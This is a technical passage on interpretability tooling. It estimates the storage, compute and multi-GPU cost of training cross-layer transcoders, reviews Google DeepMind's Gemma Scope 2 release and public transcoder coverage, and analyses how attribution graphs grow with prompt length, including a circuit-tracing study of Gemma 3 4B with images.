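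The results, however, take up a lot of space. Llama 3.2 1B produces 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each token, one input and one output at each of its 16 layers. For 300 million tokens, this comes to about 20 trillion numbers, or 39 terabytes at two bytes each. Draye and colleagues put the uncompressed cache at about 20 terabytes and reduced it to around 4. Their uncompressed figure is about half of the 39 terabytes calculated here, which would fit a cache that held half of the tokens and used each one twice.

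Int8 quantisation rounds every number to one of 256 levels, so that it fits in one byte, and stores a scale factor for each layer. A general-purpose compression program then shrinks the result. Together, the two steps reduce storage by a factor of up to 3.6.

The rounding adds a reconstruction error of 12.5%, while the CLT fails to explain 25% of the variance. If both figures measure the same thing, rounding may account for a good part of the CLT's error, because the CLT cannot predict random rounding noise in its targets, and noise in its inputs makes the prediction harder. One plausible reason for the large rounding error is that a single scale factor has to cover the largest activations in a layer, which leaves few levels for typical ones. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, had to discard tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average length, and almost all of these were the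 first token of a sequence.

Draye and colleagues found that reading activations from a cache was the fastest way to supply them, but writing the cache takes time. Caching becomes worthwhile once training uses each activation several times, for instance when researchers train several CLTs on the same data. Several machines can write the cache in parallel.

Zhuo and colleagues computed their activations during training instead. A full cache of 3.2 billion tokens for Qwen3-8B would have taken about 1,900 terabytes at two bytes per number. They kept a buffer of activations for 163,840 tokens, about 97 gigabytes, and refilled it before drawing each batch. They took at most 512 tokens from each sequence and drew batches at random from the buffer, so each batch contained tokens from many texts. Without this kind of shuffling, Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results. The drawback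 of Zhuo and colleagues' method is that the subject model also processes tokens that the CLT never uses.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trains on the same activations as a full set of per-layer transcoders, so it needs no more activation storage for the same number of training tokens.

### Splitting the CLT across chips

With Adam, the usual optimiser, training stores four numbers per parameter, which are the weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. At two bytes per number, the 20-billion-parameter CLT for Llama 3.2 1B needs about 163 gigabytes, about twice the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

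Data parallelism, the simplest way to use several chips, gives each chip a full copy of the network and a different part of the data. It doesn't help here because each copy is too large. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier CLT on the same model in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, but GPU memory limited them to an expansion factor of about 4, or roughly 8,000 features per layer. They used four-byte numbers, so by the same count the CLT needed about 41 gigabytes. An expansion factor of 8 would have needed 82 gigabytes, just over what an H100 holds.

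CLT-Forge follows Anthropic in splitting the CLT by feature. Each chip holds a share of the features, with their encoder vectors and all their decoder vectors, and every chip receives the same batch of activations. A training step then works as follows:

1. Each chip computes the activations of its own features and, from those, a partial prediction of every MLP output.
2. The chips add up their partial predictions over the network, an operation called an all-reduce, so that each has the complete prediction.
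3. Each chip compares this prediction with the true outputs and updates its own features.

With eight chips, each needs about 20 gigabytes for its share of the Llama CLT.

CLTs put more load on the network than per-layer transcoders do during the all-reduce. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a chip does the same amount of arithmetic for both, because engineers fill its memory with parameters either way. With a per-layer transcoder, the chip exchanges predictions for one layer, but with a CLT it exchanges predictions for all $L$ layers, so it needs $L$ times the bandwidth. For Llama 3.2 1B, a batch of 8,192 tokens has about 270 million predicted numbers, or half a gigabyte at two bytes each. For Qwen3-8B it is 2.4 gigabytes. On 128 GPUs, with features split in this way, Zhuo and colleagues found that communication took 0.224 seconds of a 1.025-second step.

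### Why the real run took seven times as long

The run on Llama 3.2 1B had about 37,500 steps, so each took 1.7 seconds on average. By the formula, eight chips at 50% efficiency would do the arithmetic for one step in 0.25 seconds.

The gap exists partly because 50% is a high target. Meta's engineers reached 38% to 43% when they pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, after extensive tuning. At those rates, the estimate for the CLT would be about 25 to 27 H100-hours, still far below 141.

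A second run by Draye and colleagues suggests that much of the training time does not depend on the amount of arithmetic. They trained a CLT on GPT-2, with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, in 5 hours and 4 minutes on the same kind of server. This CLT has a twelfth as many parameters as the one for Llama, yet each step took 0.7 seconds, about 40% as long as a step for Llama. The runs aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-2 run used four-byte numbers, which an H100 processes more slowly.

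Loading data is one possible bottleneck. Each step on Llama needs about a gigabyte of uncompressed activations, and all eight chips need the same gigabyte because the features are split across them. To finish a step in 0.25 seconds, the software would have to read the data from disk, decompress it, and send each chip more than four gigabytes per second.

Moving numbers between a chip's memory and its processing units also takes time, which the formula doesn't include. Zhuo and colleagues changed how the decoder was split across chips, which left the number of operations the same but reduced memory traffic and communication. The time per step fell from 1.025 to 0.552 seconds, so almost half of the original time was not spent on arithmetic.

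Their original setup was about as inefficient as the Llama run. They evaluate the decoder twice per step, the second time to revive features that have stopped activating. Counting both passes, one step takes about $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations. If all 128 GPUs were H100s and worked on the same batch, they ran at about 7% of their peak speed.

Two runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that a team with similar software would need several times the compute Anthropic estimates. At the efficiency of the Llama run, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take about 1,400 H100-hours instead of 210, and the CLT for Gemma 2 9B about 26,000 instead of 3,844.

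### Sparse decoding

Most of the arithmetic in the formula is unnecessary, because the decoder multiplies every feature's activation by that feature's decoder vectors and almost all the activations are zero on any one token. Sparse decoding looks up only the decoder vectors of active features, multiplies them by the features' activations and adds up the results.

The encoder is harder to speed up because finding the active features requires computing all of them. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that most earlier optimisation work focused on the decoder and left the encoder dense. Designs that send each token to a few smaller autoencoders still have a dense encoder in each one.

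This sets a ceiling on the savings. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the encoder and the decoder each need three large matrix multiplications per training step, one for each use of the weights. If only the encoder's forward pass remains dense, one of the six is left. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* accordingly gives a theoretical saving of up to a factor of 6. A CLT has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder weights, so its ceiling is higher:

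$$\frac{3 + 3(L+1)/2}{1} = \frac{3(L+3)}{2}$$

For the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, this is 28.5. Ameisen and colleagues give a more cautious limit of half the number of layers, which is about what remains if all three of the encoder's multiplications stay dense. They had not implemented sparse decoding. They note that JumpReLU's training method also adjusts inactive features that are close to their thresholds, and that a sparse routine would skip those adjustments. They thought it plausible that this wouldn't matter, but hadn't tested it.

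In practice, a chip performs one large dense multiplication much more efficiently than many scattered look-ups. Sparse decoding is therefore faster only when few enough features are active. Draye and colleagues measured the break-even point for a width of 2,048:

| Expansion factor | Features per layer | Break-even number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | about 20 |
| 16 | 32,768 | about 50 |
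| 32 | 65,536 | about 100 |

The break-even number of active features rises roughly in proportion to dictionary size, so larger dictionaries benefit more from sparse decoding. If the counts are per layer, sparse decoding is worthwhile only when fewer than about one feature in 650 is active.

A CLT with JumpReLU doesn't meet this condition at the start of training, when many features are active. On Llama 3.2 1B, L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through training. CLT-Forge monitors L0 and switches from dense to sparse decoding once L0 is low enough, so sparse decoding can speed up at most about two thirds of such a run. If the 17-hour run used sparse decoding, it needed less arithmetic than the formula gives, and its efficiency was below 7%.

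Zhuo and colleagues fixed L0, at 360 in their main runs, so the amount of data is known in advance. They combined sparse decoding with a different way of splitting the CLT, which Ameisen and colleagues had proposed but not built. The encoder is still split by feature, but each chip holds a slice of every decoder vector and predicts only its slice of the outputs. The chips exchange only the active features and no longer need to add up partial predictions.

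| Method on 128 GPUs | Time per step | Communication | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by feature, dense decoding | 1.025 s | 0.224 s | 1.0× |
| Decoder split by output, dense decoding | 0.552 s | 0.101 s | 1.9× |
| Decoder split by output, separate look-up and addition | 0.436 s | 0.102 s | 2.4× |
| Decoder split by output, look-up and addition in one routine | 0.355 s | 0.074 s | 2.9× |

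At these speeds, 3.2 billion tokens would take about 111 hours with the first method and 39 hours with the last. The operation counts suggest a much larger saving. By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, sparse decoding reduces the number of operations per step by a factor of about 56, even with the encoder's weight gradient still dense.

The remaining arithmetic would take an H100 only a few thousandths of a second, so almost all of the 0.355 seconds goes to other things, probably including memory access and selecting the 360 strongest features. The selection also adds communication, because each chip has to send its own 360 candidates for every token. With 128 chips, the network carries about 46,000 scores per token.

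### A model with 405 billion parameters

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the depth and width of their leading models, so any estimate for a frontier model has to assume them. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient stand-in because Meta published its depth (126 layers), width (16,384) and training compute. As an illustration, suppose someone trained a CLT on it with 100 million features and 30 billion tokens. These assumed numbers are roughly three times the features and twice the tokens of the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody knows how low the error would be.

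| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| CLT parameters | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Operations, all dense | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Share of the model's own pretraining compute | about 50% |
| H100-hours at 50% efficiency | about 11 million |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimiser | about 850 terabytes |
| Uncompressed activations for all tokens | about 250 petabytes |

The CLT would have about 260 times as many parameters as the model. For the Gemma 2 models, a CLT added 1–2% to the training compute, but here the share is about half, partly because the model is deeper and partly because the estimate assumes far more features and tokens.

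Training time depends heavily on chip efficiency. At the 7% efficiency of the open-source runs, dense training would take more than 70 million H100-hours. Pretraining the model itself took about 26 million, based on the speed Meta reports for most of its run.

Sparse decoding could remove most of the arithmetic. If only the encoder's forward pass is dense, about $10^{23}$ operations remain, 190 times fewer than for the dense CLT. The approach of Zhuo and colleagues also leaves the encoder's weight gradient dense, which raises the total to $2 \times 10^{23}$. Anthropic's cautious limit gives $3 \times 10^{23}$. All three totals are below 1% of the model's pretraining compute. Running the 405B model to produce the activations would take about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is negligible next to the compute for the dense CLT but a noticeable share of the compute for the sparse one.

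The time this would save is far less certain. At 50% efficiency, $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations take about 110,000 H100-hours. If sparse decoding gave only the 2.9-fold speedup measured on Qwen3-8B, starting from 7% efficiency, training would take about 25 million H100-hours, roughly as many as pretraining the model took. The true number is probably between the two, since the decoder makes up a larger share of the work in a 126-layer model than in a 36-layer one.

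Sparse decoding also doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because any feature may become active on the next token. Holding 850 terabytes in memory takes more than 10,000 H100s. The activations would need slightly more space than the 240-petabyte storage system that Meta built for pretraining Llama 3, though compressing them or computing them during training would reduce this.

To address the memory problem, Ameisen and colleagues suggest giving each CLT feature a single decoder vector and having all features share one learned linear map from each layer to each later layer. On the 405B model, the shared maps would have about $2 \times 10^{12}$ parameters and the encoder and decoder vectors about $3 \times 10^{12}$, making the total around 20 times smaller than the full CLT. The training state would then fit on about 540 H100s. This would work only if the features' effects on later layers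 are similar enough for shared maps to capture them, which they think is possible but had not tested.

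## Gemma Scope 2: transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters

Few research groups can afford to train a CLT on a model with billions of parameters, so most circuit tracing outside the large companies relies on transcoders that others have published. The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released on December 19, 2025. It covers all five sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes per-layer transcoders for every layer of every model, but CLTs for only the 270M and 1B models.

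### What the release contains

McDougall and colleagues trained eight transcoders for each layer, one for each combination of dictionary size (16,384 or 262,144 features per layer), L0 target (10 or 100 active features per layer), and the presence or absence of a skip connection, an extra linear path from input to output. For four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, they added a dictionary size of 65,536 and used L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. To reach these targets, they used a sparsity penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the actual L0 and the target.

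The CLTs have 262,144 or 524,288 features and L0 targets of 50 or 150. These figures appear to be totals over all layers, because the team filled each CLT with a selection of features from every layer. If so, the larger CLT on the 1B model has about 20,000 features per layer.

Each transcoder has a version for the pretrained model and one for the chat model. The team trained the first on text like Gemma's pretraining data, then finetuned a copy on conversations in which Gemma answered prompts from public chat datasets.

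The project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's blog post on the release. The stored data would fill nearly half of the storage system Meta built for Llama 3. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so at two bytes per number, its MLP input and output activations take up about 1.3 petabytes for every billion tokens.

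The CLTs probably stop at models with 1 billion parameters because a CLT's size grows with the square of the model's depth. With 262,144 features per layer, a set of per-layer transcoders for the 27B model has about 175 billion parameters. A CLT with the same features would have 2.8 trillion, and its weights, gradients and optimiser state would fill the memory of about 280 H100s.

### Building a CLT from single-layer transcoders

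Even on the small models, McDougall and colleagues first trained single-layer transcoders, which train faster and are easier to run in parallel, and then assembled the CLTs' starting weights from them.

They had trained the single-layer dictionaries with a Matryoshka loss, which rewards the first features in the list for reconstructing the output well on their own. The most important features therefore tend to come first, and taking the first few thousand from each layer seemed a natural way to fill a CLT. However, many of the features chosen in this way were near-duplicates from different layers. The team then changed the procedure:

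1. Start with the earliest layer and take the first features on its list.
2. For each one, calculate the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vectors of features in later layers, and cross off the later features that match it best.
3. Move to the next layer, take the first features that are still on its list, and repeat.

An attribution graph calculates the direct edge between two features on the same token by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the dot product in step 2. A high dot product means that the earlier feature, when active, gives the later one a strong input. This happens when both features represent the same concept, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found. But it also happens when the later feature is a real next step in the computation, such as Texas after Dallas, so the procedure could cross off that feature too.

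Training might restore such a step, but the training objective does little to encourage this. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty favours solutions that leave out features in the middle layers. A feature in an early layer can write the final result directly, which needs fewer active features than representing both steps.

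The assembled CLT also has too many active features. Lowering L0 to the final target immediately would make training unstable, so McDougall and colleagues started the target at the combined L0 of all the chosen features and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

As evidence that single-layer features are a good starting point, they show that decoder vectors in a crosscoder, a related network that reconstructs the residual stream at several layers at once, still resemble their starting values after training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because features can stay near their starting values even when those values are random. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders with a TopK rule from random weights. Most features' encoders stayed fairly close to their starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder,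 the type that Google released, most active features moved much further.

Like Draye and colleagues, the team split each CLT across many chips by feature. For the larger CLT on the 1B model, with batches of 4,096 tokens, the chips exchange roughly 120 million predicted numbers per step. If each chip held a full copy of the CLT, they would have to exchange almost 9 billion gradients per step.

It is less clear whether sparse decoding helped, or how much time it would save in a similar run. According to the paper's introduction, it makes the amount of computation grow roughly in proportion to depth instead of depth squared. In an appendix, the team reports no benefit from using it for JumpReLU models at this scale. But they typically trained multi-layer models with a different activation rule, for which sparse decoding works, and then converted them to JumpReLU.

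### Skip connections

A skip transcoder adds one matrix to the ordinary per-layer transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear. The extra matrix can handle that part, so the transcoder's features can specialise in the nonlinear part instead of having to represent both. In a CLT, each layer's matrix connects only that layer's MLP input to the same layer's MLP output.

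McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered reconstruction error at a given L0 for both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs.

That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 results, where the lower error did not improve the replacement score. Likewise, when Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated each MLP by its most active neurons, adding a skip connection and similar terms improved reconstruction but did not bring the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. A skip connection may therefore shorten a graph without making it a better account of the model. It also moves part of the computation into a dense matrix that has no features to label.

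### Graphs on Gemma 3 1B

The team then built attribution graphs on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B with both kinds of transcoder. The prompt was "The National Data Authority (N", which the model should continue with the rest of the acronym. They ranked the nodes of each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. The CLT graphs needed fewer nodes than the per-layer graphs at every share, and skip connections reduced the number of nodes needed for both.

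This agrees with Anthropic's comparison on the 18-layer model, where the CLT's graph also had shorter paths. But the Gemma result comes from one prompt, and a graph can be small because it leaves out steps that the model takes. A preliminary finding by Shabalin and Piotrowski gives some reason to worry about this. In public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the features that write most to later layers tend to resemble the model's own neurons least, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

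### Choosing between 16,384 and 262,144 features

Google DeepMind says that wider transcoders allow richer circuit analysis but can require a very large amount of computation on bigger models. Users may therefore prefer 16,384 features per layer to 262,144.

Narrow transcoders mainly save memory. For the 27B model, the weights of the wide transcoders take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and those of the narrow ones about 22. Graph size depends on L0, whatever the width. At 10 active features per layer, each token in the 27B model adds about 620 nodes, and at 100 it adds about 6,200, so a lower L0 is a better way to shrink graphs that are too large. The library by Hanna and colleagues can also reduce memory use by loading encoder and decoder weights only when needed, but its support for Gemma 3 relies on an experimental backend that is slower and uses more memory than the default.

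On the largest model the narrow transcoder has fewer features than the MLP has neurons:

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons per layer | 16,384 features, per neuron | 262,144 features, per neuron | Median replacement score, 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 2.4 | 38 | 0.62 |
| 4B | 10,240 | 1.6 | 26 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 15,360 | 1.1 | 17 | 0.50 |
| 27B | 21,504 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.49 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the replacement scores from up to 200 graphs per model, using short prompts and the transcoders with the lower L0. The score falls as the models grow, even with the wide dictionaries. Larger models have both more layers and fewer features per neuron, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two is responsible. Public transcoders for Qwen3 have the same weakness. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that they have 163,840 features per layer at every model size,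 and a median replacement score of 0.49 at 8 billion parameters and 0.40 at 14 billion.

Nobody seems to have published the scores for the narrow Gemma transcoders. If reconstruction error scaled with dictionary size as it does for the CLTs on Qwen3-8B (an exponent of −0.16), a dictionary one sixteenth the size would have about 1.6 times the error at the same L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against any transcoder with an expansion factor below 4, which apparently means fewer than four features per neuron. By that standard, 16,384 features are too few for every Gemma 3 model except the smallest.

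Gemma Scope 2 also gives evidence that wide dictionaries are less useful than their size suggests. It compares pairs of TopK transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, identical except for their random starting weights. The two transcoders in a pair shared 9,800 features when each had about 32,000, 20,400 when each had about 256,000, and 22,000 when each had a million. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the starting weights. JumpReLU transcoders did better, sharing 67,000 features at a width of 262,144. For a study of one behaviour on the 27B model, the wide transcoder with a low L0 still looks like the safer choice if the hardware allows it.

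### Which open models have public transcoders

Gemma 3 27B appears to be the largest open model with public transcoders on every layer. It was the largest model on the list supported by Hanna and colleagues' library in May 2026, and the largest among the 13 public transcoder sets that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested in October 2026. Public CLTs cover much smaller models. Besides the two Gemma 3 models, these include Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and, from BluelightAI's *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3*, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

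The library's one larger CLT has about 131,000 features and is for GPT-OSS 20B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. In such a model, each layer's MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The October test didn't measure this CLT's quality, because all 13 sets in the test were for dense models, which have no router.

Sparse autoencoders are available for models with more than 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of these tools, announced support for Llama 3.3 70B in its 2025 *fall update*, using an autoencoder from Goodfire. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, a set of autoencoders for seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion parameters, according to a summary of the release. These autoencoders read the residual stream and do not replace the MLPs, so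 they cannot supply the linear edges of an attribution graph.

No public suite of transcoders seems to cover a trillion-parameter model, which would be about 37 times the size of Gemma 3 27B. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most leading open models are also mixtures of experts, which adds to the difficulty. They tried a transcoder on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That layer has 256 experts with 512 neurons each and one shared expert of the same size, for a total of 131,584 neurons. Even a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron. Theirs had features matching just 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when they started training from the neurons' own weights. In practice, they advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models at all. This is a strong conclusion from a single layer, but nobody has published a result that contradicts it.

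### Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders

The team behind the largest public suite no longer prioritizes basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team had tested whether the autoencoders help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, did better and needed little compute. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from separate experiments, in which probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat the baselines under difficult conditions.

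In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalised the lesson. It describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where researchers can measure progress with proxy tasks, and it recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's chain of thought. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, where adding a fixed vector to the activations worked better than complex methods. McDougall and colleagues say they are still interested in large-scale circuit analysis but less excited about new autoencoder designs.

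A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post objected that researchers can hardly ever predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their theories around applications within ten years. This is true, but the same argument would justify almost any research programme, so it gives no reason to spend a fixed budget on transcoders in particular.

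The harmful-intent test used a concept chosen in advance and labelled examples of it. This setup suits a probe, but not the search for steps that researchers had not guessed, which is what Lindsey and colleagues have in mind. The probing results are therefore evidence against autoencoders as detectors, but little evidence about attribution graphs. Google DeepMind could still reasonably ask for a task on which a graph leads researchers to an answer they would have missed by prompting the model or reading its chain of thought.

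## Gemma 3 with an image in the prompt: graph size and prompt length

Researchers train a transcoder once per model, but they have to compute a new attribution graph for every prompt. The computation a graph needs grows much faster than the length of the prompt, so most published graphs are for prompts of a sentence or two. Images are a good test of longer prompts, because a single picture can add hundreds of tokens. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (February 2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt. Each graph took 20 minutes to compute, and the software explored less than 2% of the active features.

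### How a graph grows

Let $L_0$ be the number of features active on one token, summed over all layers, and let $T$ be the number of tokens in the prompt. The graph then has about

$$N \approx L_0\,T$$

feature nodes. The software stores the edges in a table with a row for each target and a column for each source, so the table has about $N^2$ entries. To fill in one row, the software runs a backward pass from the target through the tokens before it. With $N$ rows and up to $T$ tokens per pass, the total work is roughly proportional to

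$$N\,T \approx L_0\,T^2$$

The table's size and the amount of computation both grow with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt 100 times as long makes each 10,000 times as large.

The table below uses the L0 of Anthropic's two largest CLTs, which is 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rows with 620 active features are for Gemma 3 27B, with 10 active per-layer transcoder features in each of its 62 layers. Memory is calculated at four bytes per number.

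| Active features per token | Tokens in prompt | Feature nodes | Full edge table | Tokens covered by all backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 10 | 880 | 3 MB | 8,800 |
| 88 | 1,000 | 88,000 | 31 GB | 88 million |
| 88 | 100,000 | 8.8 million | 310 TB | 880 billion |
| 235 | 10 | 2,350 | 22 MB | 23,500 |
| 235 | 1,000 | 235,000 | 221 GB | 235 million |
| 235 | 100,000 | 23.5 million | 2,200 TB | 2.35 trillion |
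| 620 | 10 | 6,200 | 154 MB | 62,000 |
| 620 | 1,000 | 620,000 | 1.5 TB | 620 million |
| 620 | 100,000 | 62 million | 15,000 TB | 6.2 trillion |

None of this is a problem at ten tokens. At 1,000 tokens, or about a page and a half of text, the table for Haiku would fill the memory of almost three H100s. At 100,000 tokens, the backward passes for Haiku would cover more tokens in total than the 2 trillion in Gemma 2 2B's pretraining data.

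Careful programming can reduce these numbers by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how fast they grow. An edge runs only from an earlier layer to a later one, and only from the same token or an earlier one. In a long prompt, about half of all pairs of nodes meet each condition, so only about a quarter of the table's entries can be nonzero. A backward pass also covers only half of the prompt on average. Even for the ten-token Haiku prompt, a quarter of the table is about 1.4 million entries, consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' remark that the number of edges can reach the millions on short prompts.

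The estimate leaves out token embeddings and error nodes (one per layer and token). These nodes have no inputs, so they add columns to the table but no backward passes.

Per-layer transcoders make the problem worse on deep models because, if each layer has a fixed number of active features, the total per token is proportional to the number of layers. With Gemma Scope 2's denser transcoders (6,200 active features per token on Gemma 3 27B), the full table for a 1,000-token prompt would take 154 TB.

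An H100 with nothing else in its memory can hold a table with about 141,000 rows and 141,000 columns. The longest prompt that fits is about 1,600 tokens at an L0 of 88, 600 tokens at an L0 of 235, 230 at 620 and 23 at 6,200.

### Adaptive construction

Most of the edges don't matter for the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges, though the exact numbers depend on the length of the prompt. It is wasteful to compute a full table and then discard nearly all of it. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph adaptively, starting at the output and working backwards:

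1. Run a backward pass from each output node. This gives the direct edges into the output from every active feature, token and error node.
2. Estimate each node's influence on the output from the paths found so far.
3. Take the most influential feature nodes that are still unexplored and run a backward pass from each, which gives the edges into them.
4. Estimate influence again, because the new edges may have revealed new paths. Count any node that is still unexplored as an error node.
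5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the number of explored nodes reaches a budget.

Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 20% from a hundred weak features that contribute 0.2% each. The software explores A first and finds that 80% of A's input comes from feature C. C has no direct edge to the output, but its influence is now 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which puts it ahead of B at 0.3. If the limit is two nodes, the software stops after A and C. The graph then shows that B contributes 30% of the output's input but not what activated B.

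Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library has a limit of this kind. The default is 7,500 feature nodes, and the library runs 256 backward passes at a time, so a graph that reaches the limit takes about 30 batches.

With a fixed budget, the number of backward passes doesn't depend on prompt length, so the total work rises only in proportion to the length of each pass. The edge table has 7,500 rows. For a 1,000-token prompt at an L0 of 235, it takes up about 7 GB, compared with 221 GB for the full table.

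The drawback is that a fixed node budget covers a smaller share of the active features as the prompt gets longer. At an L0 of 235, a budget of 7,500 nodes is enough to explore every active feature in a prompt of up to 32 tokens. The same budget covers about 3% of the active features at 1,000 tokens and 0.03% at 100,000.

### What a budget can miss

The software can only follow paths through nodes it has already explored, so its estimate of a node's influence is a lower bound. Suppose a feature D is the only input to all hundred weak features in the example. D's real influence is then 0.2, but the software can detect this influence only by exploring the weak features, which are far down the queue. Exploring one of them raises its estimate for D to just 0.002.

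A long prompt probably makes this more common, because the same information can reach the output through many tokens. For example, an image of a planet may activate similar features on dozens of image tokens, each with a small share of the influence on the output.

Some evidence supports ranking features by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The experiment doesn't measure how much an unfinished graph leaves out.

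Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the same budget of 7,500 and say that the nodes left out are unlikely to be important. This is plausible for their prompts, which are mostly one or two short sentences. It is less clear for a prompt with several hundred tokens, where the budget excludes nearly all the active features. One could check by tracing a long prompt with budgets of 7,500 and 15,000 and seeing whether the main paths change.

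### An image as 256 tokens

Gemma 3 4B takes both images and text as input. Its vision encoder, a separate network called SigLIP, divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 vectors. The language model processes these vectors as if they were tokens in the prompt. A typical prompt in the study, a picture of Mars followed by "This is the planet", had roughly 265 tokens, almost all of them from the image.

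Yang and colleagues trained their own per-layer transcoders for the model's 34 layers, with 163,840 features each. A TopK rule kept the 48 most active features in every layer. They trained on 144,000 text sequences and 216,000 images with captions or questions, which took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

Transcoders trained on data that included images had lower reconstruction error in every layer than transcoders trained on text alone, with the largest difference in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that images make the model's representations easier to explain. But they tested each set of transcoders on the kind of data it was trained on, so the difference may only mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct than text tokens. Testing both sets on the same prompts with images would have been more useful for circuit tracing.

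With 48 active features in each of 34 layers, every token adds 1,632 feature nodes, and the image alone adds about 418,000. A full edge table for these nodes would take about 350 GB at the two bytes per number the researchers used. The image also has 8,704 error nodes, which is more than the feature budget.

In ordinary text, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, but Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions. A feature on one image token can therefore have an edge to a later-layer feature on any other image token. As a result, about half of the entries for pairs of image features can be non-zero, instead of a quarter. Yang and colleagues adapted the graph computation to allow for this.

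They otherwise kept the usual settings. The software explored at most 7,500 feature nodes, about 1.7% of the active ones. It then pruned the graph with the default thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100.

This works out at about 0.16 seconds per explored node if the software used the whole budget. At that speed, exploring all the active features would take about 19 hours.

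### What the image graphs showed

The Mars graph is the clearest result. In the earlier layers, a general visual feature for planets feeds into more specific ones, which lead to a feature that combines the look of Mars with the word "Mars". This combined feature contributes the most to the output. Across the examples, the researchers found features that represent both an image and its meaning only from about layer 20 onwards.

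The Mars image also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it showed neither. A researcher would be unlikely to test for a space shuttle in a picture of a planet, so this is a small example of the steps that Lindsey and colleagues hope to find with circuit tracing because researchers wouldn't guess them.

To test the Mars graph, Yang and colleagues traced the same words with a picture of Earth. They then ran the Mars prompt, suppressed its mid-layer visual features for Mars and switched on the Earth features from the other graph. The later features and the output changed to Earth. This is reasonable evidence that the mid-layer features carry the planet's identity. However, the researchers ran the interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection. Intervening on the original model would have been a stronger test.

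The graph for a picture of a sea otter included a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike. It also had a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. "Sea otter" is two tokens, so the researchers needed two graphs.

Yang and colleagues found many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph, and they think a cross-layer transcoder might reduce this duplication. For tasks such as arithmetic, they found it hard to tell whether a feature took part in the calculation or represented its result. They also grouped features by hand, which was laborious and made the graphs hard to evaluate quantitatively. Their study covers only one model.

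### The hand with six fingers

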